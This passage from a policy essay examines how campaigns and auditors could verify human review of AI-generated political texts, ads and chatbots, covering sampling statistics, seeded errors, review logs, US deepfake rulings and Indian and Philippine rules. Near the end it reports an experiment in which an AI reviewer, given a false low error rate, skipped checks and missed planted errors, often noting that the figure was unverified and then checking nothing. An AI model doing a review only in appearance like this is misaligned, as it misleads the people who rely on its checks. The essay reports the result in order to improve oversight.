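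In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the renewal pilot. State officials responded in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

The numbers in the acne pilot would be too small for mass texting. If a reviewer finds no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 30,000 errors in a million texts. After 500 clean cases, the limit falls to about 0.6%, or 6,000 errors. A campaign that wanted to rule out an error rate above one in a thousand would need about 3,000 clean cases. It would also need a reviewer who could be relied on to notice errors, because a volunteer who approves everything will record no errors for any system.

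A busy chatbot could reach such a number quickly. The bot in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race drew replies from about 500 people a day, so 3,000 conversations would have taken roughly six days. The cases also have to resemble one another, which is harder to achieve. Acne doesn't change much in a year, but a campaign may face a new scandal and a new attack in the same week, and its vendor may replace the language model between them. A good record from one week is therefore weak evidence of how well the chatbot will handle new questions the next.

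If a campaign relaxed its review over time, the review would also be lightest just before the vote, when mistakes are hardest to correct. Utah can relax its checks on a schedule because a mistake in the eleventh month is no worse than one in the first.

A short campaign could still earn lighter review for ordinary subjects that stay the same, such as event times or the candidate's published positions, but voting information should never qualify. The count should start again when the model, instructions or fact sheet changes in substance. A vendor could build a longer record by running the same configuration for many campaigns, although each campaign's fact sheet would still need its own test.

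### Who could impose the rule

US campaigns have to act without waiting for a single national standard. Shapanka argues in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that without federal rules or agreement among the states, campaigns, vendors and AI developers have to manage the risks under outdated rules written for other problems. Each body that could impose a review rule has a different weakness.

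A legislature has the widest reach because only a law could bind an outside group such as Defend Our Courts, which ran the Wisconsin bot. But US legislatures face constitutional limits on regulating political speech.

An election authority could write the detailed schedule and update it faster than a legislature, as Brazil's electoral court did with its rules on chatbots. It would need the legal power, and some authorities answer to elected politicians. Officials who could demand a candidate's unpublished drafts shortly before the vote might be tempted to misuse them. It would be safer to let the authority inspect records only after the vote, except when a campaign may be giving out false voting information.

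Parties can require review without a new law by making it a condition of funding or access to their voter data. Enforcement is a problem because a party is unlikely to punish a candidate who has just won with a misleading ad. Parties also can't bind independent groups.

A platform that carries ads could ask for the reviewer's name and sources when a campaign uploads an AI-made video. The platform could not verify most of this information, and emails and texts would never pass through it. A California law went further and would have required platforms to remove political deepfakes that users reported close to an election. A federal judge struck it down, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025).

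Vendors of email and texting software are best placed to make the rule work day to day, because their software can hold a message until someone approves it from a second account and can record what that person saw. Vendors currently tend to leave compliance to the customer. NGP VAN's *Political Campaigning*, a guide to its texting service, tells campaigns that they are "ultimately responsible" for following the law. A vendor that insisted on review might lose business to one that didn't. A party could remove most of that disadvantage by imposing the rule on every vendor its campaigns use. A party rule built into vendors' software therefore looks like the most practical route in the United States.

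### What US courts would allow

The First Amendment limits how government can regulate political speech, but it doesn't stop a party or company from setting its own rules. Recent rulings on state deepfake laws suggest how courts might treat a legal duty to review.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down a state law on deceptive election content that was made with AI or digitally altered. The court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to have a compelling reason for restricting speech and to use the least restrictive means. It accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but found that the law covered too much speech. The law also let almost anyone who received such content sue, which the court feared would encourage malicious lawsuits.

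The law also covered content that could harm a candidate's chances but not flattering fakes. The court considered this viewpoint discrimination. A review law that required source checks for attacks on opponents but not for praise would have the same defect.

A court struck down a similar Hawaii law in January 2026. The law banned recklessly distributing "materially deceptive media" that risked harming a candidate or changing how people vote (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026), but exempted material with a clear disclaimer. According to Calvert's *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026), Judge Shanlyn Park again found a compelling interest but thought the state had less restrictive options, including crowd-sourced fact-checking, corrections by the state and public education.

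Calvert welcomes the decision as a protection for satire. That argument is strong for a public video, which rivals and reporters can answer, but weaker for a private text conversation that only one voter sees or a message sent the night before the election. Calvert quotes an old Supreme Court opinion in favour of answering speech with more speech, but that opinion includes the condition "if there be time".

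Montana's anti-deepfake law applies in the 60 days before voting and exempts satire. A political group challenged it after sending mailers with doctored pictures of politicians holding pride flags. *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the state's commissioner dismissed complaints about the mailers on 20 August because they were satire, but the group continued its challenge. In September, Judge Susan Watters found that the challenge was likely to succeed and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. According to *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026), the order protects the group and its organiser from enforcement, so other campaigns can't assume that it covers them.

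Montana's law applies to anyone who "knew or should have known" that a communication was a deepfake. That wording would give campaigns a reason to check for deepfakes, because they couldn't escape liability by choosing not to check, as they sometimes can under defamation law.

Minnesota can still enforce its ban on political deepfakes while a lawsuit proceeds. A federal appeals court refused to block the law because the legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Other states therefore can't treat the decision as a ruling that such a ban is constitutional.

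None of these laws required human review. A state could fairly argue that a review law is different because it bans nothing and only makes campaigns check what they say. But the law would still delay political speech, make it more expensive and punish people who skipped a step. It would also regulate speech based on its subject, so a court would probably use strict scrutiny.

The state would then have to show that review works, and the experiments on reviewers would hurt its case. If people often miss more than half of the planted errors, a judge may ask why every campaign should have to pay for review. The state's case is much stronger for polling places and election dates, because a reviewer can check them against an official list. The court in *Kohls* also suggested that California could have limited its law to demonstrably false statements about subjects such as the time, date, place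 or manner of voting. A review law limited to AI messages on those subjects would have the best chance of surviving, though one trial court's suggestion doesn't guarantee that it would.

### The burden on small campaigns

A campaign with four staff might use AI for 20 ordinary posts and five claims about candidates each week. If each post takes five minutes to review and each claim takes 20, review takes 200 minutes. Checking voting information for ten minutes every day brings the weekly total to four and a half hours. Four people can manage that, but a school board candidate with a job and no staff might lose two of her few free evenings.

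She also can't provide an independent reader by herself. She may be able to answer voters' questions only because of AI. An incumbent with a press office will find the same rule much easier to follow. Critics can fairly say that review rules would take away part of the advantage AI gives candidates with little money.

An exemption based on reach would be better than a simpler one based on budget, because a campaign with little money can now send a very large number of messages. Content that goes to fewer than 1,000 people, for example, might need only the candidate's own check, unless it concerns voting or shows a synthetic likeness. For content with a larger reach, a local party could share one trained reviewer among ten candidates, and an independent candidate could ask a volunteer who had no part in the drafting. The record could be a spreadsheet with a link to each source.

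The penalty for a first paperwork mistake should be a warning, since a fine that a Senate campaign could easily pay could end a council campaign. Rivals should be able to report a suspected breach but not sue over every missing entry. Otherwise, the candidate with more lawyers could use the rule to keep the other busy with lawsuits until polling day.

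## How could an auditor tell whether the review worked?

Suppose a rival accuses a campaign of sending a million AI-written texts without proper review, and the party sends an auditor. The campaign shows him a log in which a named person approved every text. He still has to find out whether the review took place, whether it could have changed anything and whether it caught faults. A campaign can do well on one of these and badly on the others. A volunteer who approves 300 texts an hour may open every one but have no time to check it and no power to change the wording. A communications director with the time and power to fix errors may still miss most of them.

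| Question | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did review take place? | The review log, compared with the sending software's records | How carefully anyone read |
| Could it have changed anything? | The reviewer's permissions, her time per draft and the fate of drafts she rejected | Whether she used her power well |
| Did it catch faults? | Seeded errors and an independent check of released messages | Faults unlike the seeded ones, or that the auditor also misses |

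The auditor can test whether the reviewer is able to stop a message. He adds a harmless draft addressed to his own phone, asks her to reject it and waits to see whether it arrives. He should also check whether the digital director sent any of the last few drafts she rejected.

### What a useful log contains

For campaign messages, these would be the most useful fields in a review log:

| Field | What an auditor can do with it | How it can mislead |
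|---|---|---|
| The text the reviewer saw and the text that went out | Find changes made after approval | If the log holds only a template, it omits what software added |
| Names of the drafter and the reviewer | Check that they were different people, and question them | Volunteers may share an account |
| Times of opening and decision | Spot approvals too quick for reading | A draft can sit open while the reviewer gets coffee |
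| Each factual claim and its source | Open the source and compare | Someone may paste in a link without reading the page |
| Decision, changes and reasons | See whether review ever alters anything | Moving a comma counts as a change |
| Versions of the model, prompt and fact sheet | Find approvals that are out of date | A vendor may update the model without telling the campaign |
| Time of release and number of recipients | Find late approvals and judge the possible harm | A message that skipped review may have no entry |

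The auditor should start with the messages that were sent and look for each one's approval, because some may be missing from the review log. If the email software delivered 40,000 messages and the log covers 39,200, then 800 went out with no recorded review. An auditor who started from the log would miss those 800, and would also have missed Cuomo's video about Mamdani, which nobody had approved, according to the campaign.

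Review times can help auditors find careless reviews, but they are less useful for proving that a review was careful, because some reviewers will just leave each draft open for longer once they learn that auditors look at the times.

Counting reviews can also mislead an auditor. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed how people review code in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Among changes with no sign of AI authorship, the share that another person had formally reviewed was about 80% in both early 2024 and mid-2026. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. Contributors were submitting much more code by then, and some of it may have needed little comment. But an auditor who tracked only the share of changes reviewed would have missed the drop in comments.

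### Why a 99% approval rate proves so little

An auditor can't tell from the approval rate alone whether the review worked. If a reviewer passes 9,900 of 10,000 drafts unchanged and rejects or corrects the other 100, her approval rate is 99%. If exactly those 100 were faulty, she judged every draft correctly. If 1,000 were faulty, she caught at most 100 and let at least 900 through. If none were faulty, she raised 100 false alarms.

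A reviewer's approval rate limits how many faulty drafts she can have caught, because she can't have caught more than she stopped or changed. The auditor also needs to know how many drafts were faulty before review, which he can estimate by having someone check a random sample of the original drafts. If 5% of them contain a false claim, a reviewer who approved 99% of drafts unchanged caught at most a fifth of the faulty ones. She may have caught none, since the drafts she stopped or changed could all have been good.

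A rule shouldn't set a target for rejections either. A volunteer who has to reject at least 3% of drafts can meet the target by rejecting every thirtieth one.

### Planting errors to measure detection

An auditor can measure detection directly by seeding errors, because he knows where each one is. If he plants 50 and the reviewers catch 40, their measured detection rate is 80%, but 50 errors are too few to pin down the true rate. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 67% to 89%.

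Even with a detection rate of 80%, many faulty drafts can get through in a large mailing. If 1% of a million drafts are faulty, reviewers who catch 80% of those 10,000 drafts miss 2,000. Across the whole interval for the detection rate, they would miss between about 1,100 and 3,300.

This calculation assumes that the planted faults are as hard to notice as the real ones. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, planted wrong figures in short financial briefs. The AI reviewer caught 89% of the figures taken from another company, perhaps because the same number then appeared twice. For the other kinds of error, it caught between 44% and 67%. An auditor who planted only figures from another company would have greatly overestimated how well the reviewer caught errors.

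A campaign should therefore plant several kinds of error, such as a wrong date, an invented endorsement and a misleading description of a real vote, and report the catch rate for each kind separately. Each rate will be less precise because it is based on fewer errors. If reviewers catch eight of ten errors of one kind, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%, so the reviewers could be either mediocre or excellent.

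The calculation also assumes that reviewers work as they normally do. If one real draft in a thousand is faulty, 5,000 drafts contain about five faults. Adding 50 seeded errors makes faults eleven times as common, and people find common faults more easily than rare ones, so the measured rate will probably be too high. Spreading the 50 errors over 50,000 drafts would only double the frequency. But reviewing that many drafts at 300 an hour takes 167 hours, and only a large campaign would do that much reviewing anyway.

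The auditor must count false alarms as well, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches 50 out of 50.

The worst outcome would be sending a planted falsehood to voters. The auditor can largely prevent this by addressing every seeded draft to a phone number or email account that he controls. The sending software should also have a list of the seeded drafts and block them whatever the reviewer decides. Someone other than the reviewer should keep the list and compare the totals after each session. If the reviewer stopped 40 of 50 seeded drafts, the software should have blocked the other ten. Airport security uses a similar method. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, so the test doesn't involve a real weapon.

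Reviewers should know that some drafts contain seeded errors, but not where they are. The auditor should keep a dated copy of the list of seeded errors outside the campaign. Without it, few people would believe that a leaked draft with an invented charge against the opponent was a test.

Seeding doesn't suit a chatbot's live conversations because it would mean giving real voters false answers. Instead, the auditor can pose as a voter, text the bot a question that should go to a person, and record whether it reaches one and how long the answer takes.

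### Checking what voters received

Seeded errors measure the reviewer. To learn what voters received, the auditor has to check messages that the campaign actually released.

An auditor who checks *n* random messages and finds no faults can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because, if a share *p* of the messages is faulty, the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor would need to check about 3,000 random messages and find no faults.

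Even if the auditor finds no faults among the 3,000 messages, as many as 1,000 in a million could be faulty. A single fault would raise that upper bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%. To bring it back below 0.1%, the auditor would have to check about 4,700 messages in all and find no second fault.

The arithmetic holds only if the auditor draws the sample himself from a complete list and recognises every fault. Both conditions are easy to break. A vendor that supplies 3,000 "typical" conversations could leave out the bad ones. An auditor who notices only 80% of faults needs about 3,750 apparently clean messages, and a hurried auditor has the same weaknesses as a hurried reviewer.

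The messages must also be separate pieces of evidence. If any faults are in the templates, checking 3,000 texts made from 40 templates is closer to doing 40 checks. The system has to stay the same too, because a clean sample from September is weak evidence about a bot whose vendor replaced its language model in October.

A sample of released messages may be free of faults because the AI wrote accurate drafts, even if the reviewer never read them. To measure the effect of review, the auditor can also sample drafts from before review. If 1% of drafts and 0.2% of released messages are faulty, review removed about 80% of the faults, and these were real faults rather than seeded ones. But samples of 3,000 drafts and 3,000 released messages would contain only about 30 and six faulty ones, so the estimate would be rough. For most campaigns, combining seeded errors with a sample of released messages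 is probably a better use of the auditor's time.

### When could a campaign stop checking?

A campaign may reasonably ask when its AI is accurate enough to do without review. According to Lijo, checking is worthwhile if the errors it would catch are expected to cost more than the check.

In Lijo's experiment, one AI model reviewed briefs written by another. Each brief contained nine figures about three companies, and the reviewer could look up each figure in the companies' official filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as a loss of ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. By the 3/*n* rule, about 67 briefs without an error are enough to show that the rate is lower. The drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which put its rate below about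 2.1%. Lijo concludes that review was unnecessary given those times, but that this could be known only because someone had counted the errors.

Lijo also tested what happens when the reviewing model is told the wrong error rate. Of 40 briefs, 12 contained a planted error. When the instructions gave the true rate of 30%, the model caught all 12. When they gave a rate of 3%, it looked up nothing for 29 of the 40 briefs and missed nine errors. Adding a warning to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

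These results come from a single model that may just have done the arithmetic in its instructions, so they don't show how people would behave. But a campaign could easily give its staff the same false confidence. A careless team that finds one fault in a thousand drafts will report an error rate of 0.1%, and the next team will see little reason to check. The evidence for relaxing review should therefore come from an independent audit, not from the reviewers' own record.

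A campaign could apply the same calculation to its texts. If checking a text takes one minute and a false claim takes ten hours to correct, checking is worthwhile when more than one text in 600 contains a false claim. The auditor would have to find no false claims in about 1,800 texts to show that the rate is lower.

This calculation is weak because errors mostly harm people outside the campaign. A voter who goes to the wrong polling place loses her vote, and an opponent may lose support over a vote he never cast, while the campaign might spend five minutes on a correction. A campaign that counted only its own time would stop checking much too early. The calculation is reasonable for a wrong start time at a rally, but not for voting information or attacks on an opponent.

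### Asking reviewers to explain what they approved

All of these methods need many messages, so a campaign that releases five television advertisements can't measure a detection rate. An auditor can still question the people who approved the advertisements.

Bodkin and colleagues propose such "comprehension audits" for companies that build the most advanced AI, where AI now writes most of the code. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and studies it without telling the people responsible, then calls them to a meeting at short notice so that they have little time to cram. They must explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find documents but not to answer questions. The auditor judges how well they understood the work when they approved it, and gives a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company must pause any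 release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem.

In a campaign, this check could take 15 minutes. The auditor might choose last week's ad about property taxes and ask the communications director which eleven votes it refers to, where she checked them and what she would have done if two had been procedural. Someone who opened the sources can answer easily. The questions test what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, which a log can't record.

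Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits it takes to discover a widespread problem. If a quarter of all work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 90 audits are needed for the same chance. A campaign with a handful of ads could audit all of them.

The method doesn't suit the volunteer, who can't be expected to remember one text out of 300. For mass messages, the auditor should question whoever approved the template, fact sheet or chatbot instructions. The method also doesn't test honesty. The state senate candidate who knew that eight of the eleven votes were procedural and ran the ad anyway could answer every question correctly.

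Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at an AI company, let alone in a campaign. Bodkin and colleagues recognise that the audits could turn staff into scapegoats, the danger Elish describes. They would forbid punishing individuals and make the organisation face the consequences instead. That protection may be hard to maintain in a campaign, where a manager can let someone go after the election without giving a reason.

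### What India and the Philippines require

Two election authorities already require campaigns to register relevant material or keep records of it. One is the Election Commission of India, which told parties on 24 October 2025 to keep internal records of all AI-generated campaign material, including who created it and when. Joy's *Contaminating level-playing field* reports that parties must hand over these records for verification if the commission asks. They must also label AI-generated or altered images, audio and video, and name the organisation responsible. The advisory applies to all general elections and by-elections until further notice, according to Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns*.

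This goes further than the EU's code of practice, which doesn't require a log of each review. But the reported fields don't identify a reviewer. An auditor could find out who made a video of an opponent and when, but not whether anyone had checked it. Adding the reviewer's name, the sources and the decision would fix that with little extra work.

There is little evidence of how the commission uses the records. The Election Commission of India's *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026), a press note from 19 April, reports action on more than 11,000 social media posts in about five weeks. That total includes breaches of the election code and false stories about voting, and the note doesn't specify how many posts involved AI. It repeats the labelling rule but doesn't mention the records or any inspection of them.

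Enforcement also looks weak for the rules whose compliance the public can check. *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* (Waghre, 2026) describes a series of divisive posts from official accounts of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and finds that few, if any, followed the labelling rules. Before the final phase of voting in a 2024 state election, the party's account posted audio clips that accused rivals of a scam, and fact-checkers judged at least three to be AI-generated. Waghre found no public evidence that the commission had acted, and the posts were still online more than a year later. If the commission doesn't act on material that anyone can see, parties have little reason to expect it to ask for private records.

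For the 2025 elections, a resolution by the Philippine Commission on Elections (Comelec) instead required candidates and parties to register their official campaign accounts, websites and podcasts by 13 December 2024 and to disclose AI use in campaign materials, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Manila Times (2024) reported that Comelec amended the resolution in November 2024 to exempt private individuals and organisations from registering. ABS-CBN's *Comelec* (2024) explains that the rules don't regulate what campaigns say, and that Comelec could ask platforms to take down unregistered accounts.

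Comelec was still using registration in October 2026, when it required candidates in a special election in Batanes province to register their online campaign platforms (Boton, 2026, *Batanes special poll bets must register official socmed accounts*). But Radyo Pilipinas' *COMELEC, umaasa na magkaroon ng bagong batas Vs Pekeng accounts* (2026) reported on 4 December that Comelec's chairman, George Garcia, wanted a new law against fake accounts and paid influencers, which suggests that he thinks the existing rules are insufficient.

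Registration gives an auditor the list of accounts needed to check that every released message has an approval, but it doesn't show that anyone reviewed a post. The exemption leaves a large gap, because a campaign can have a friendly private account post what it would rather not post itself. Even so, a list of official accounts combined with India's records and a reviewer's name would be more useful than either country's current rule.

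### Who should audit, and what they could see

A campaign can seed errors itself, using someone outside the team that drafts the messages. It has good reason to do this honestly, because it wants to know whether its reviewers catch errors, but much less reason to publish a bad result. Voters therefore shouldn't rely on a detection rate that a campaign has measured itself.

Bodkin and colleagues point out that auditors may go easy on an organisation that pays them or controls their access, so hiring an outside firm helps less than it seems to. They consider mandatory external audits stronger if the organisation can't choose its auditor. Parties could arrange this by paying into a common fund and drawing an auditor for each campaign by lot from a list they all accept.

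An election authority doesn't depend on campaigns for money, but it may not be independent of politics. Opposition parties in India allege that the Election Commission has favoured the BJP, according to Waghre. A party that believes this won't willingly give the commission its unpublished material. Public authorities are better suited to setting the method and publishing the results, leaving the inspection to auditors whom the parties have accepted.

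For texting and chatbots, most of the evidence belongs to vendors. A campaign should write access to transcripts and logs into the contract, because the vendor has no reason to volunteer them after a complaint. The auditor also needs a message count from outside the vendor's log. If the campaign pays by the message, the invoice provides one. If a campaign paid for 1.1 million texts and the vendor's log contains a million, the auditor should ask about the other 100,000 before drawing a sample.

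Campaigns will want to keep their drafts, prompts and target lists from rivals, so auditors can sign confidentiality agreements, read the material on the campaign's own computers and publish only totals. A campaign can also prove that it kept a log without showing it to anyone before the vote. Each evening, it computes a digital fingerprint of the day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and sends the code to the auditor. After the election, it hands over the log, and the auditor recomputes the code to check that nobody has rewritten the entries. A matching code shows that the entries existed on that date, but they could still be false.

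Voters' privacy is a harder problem. People may tell a campaign chatbot about a conviction, an illness or their views on abortion, and those who know they are writing to a machine may not expect a stranger to read it. The vendor can replace phone numbers with codes, but a message can still identify its writer if it mentions her street and her employer. The auditor should read only the conversations in his sample and take no copies, and the campaign should say in its first text that people may read the replies. Some voters might reasonably decide not to reply after reading that.

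### Audits that finish too late

Checking 3,000 messages at three minutes each takes 150 hours, or more than nine working days for two auditors. If the campaign sends its largest batch on the Saturday before a Tuesday election, the auditors will finish the week after the election. Their findings can still support a fine or a better rule for the next election, but they will come too late to help anyone who received a false text.

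Auditors can finish a smaller audit in time. Two people can check 300 messages in a day, and if they find no faults, the fault rate is probably below 1%. That estimate is too imprecise to certify a system, but the check will usually reveal a badly faulty one. During the last two weeks of the campaign, auditors should spend most of their time on voting information, because they can check it quickly and a correction can still prevent someone from losing their vote.

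An auditor's power also needs limits just before an election. A failed comprehension audit would pause releases, and in the last week of a campaign that could silence a candidate over a mistaken finding. It would be safer to let the auditor stop an AI system from answering questions about voting, while people at the campaign can still write and send what they like. He should report other findings to the campaign and publish them after the vote.

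Campaigns often disband within weeks of the result, closing their software accounts and leaving nobody to explain entries in the log. A rule that allows audits after election day should therefore require the campaign to name someone who will answer questions, set aside money for the work and leave a complete copy of the log with the party or the auditor before the accounts close.
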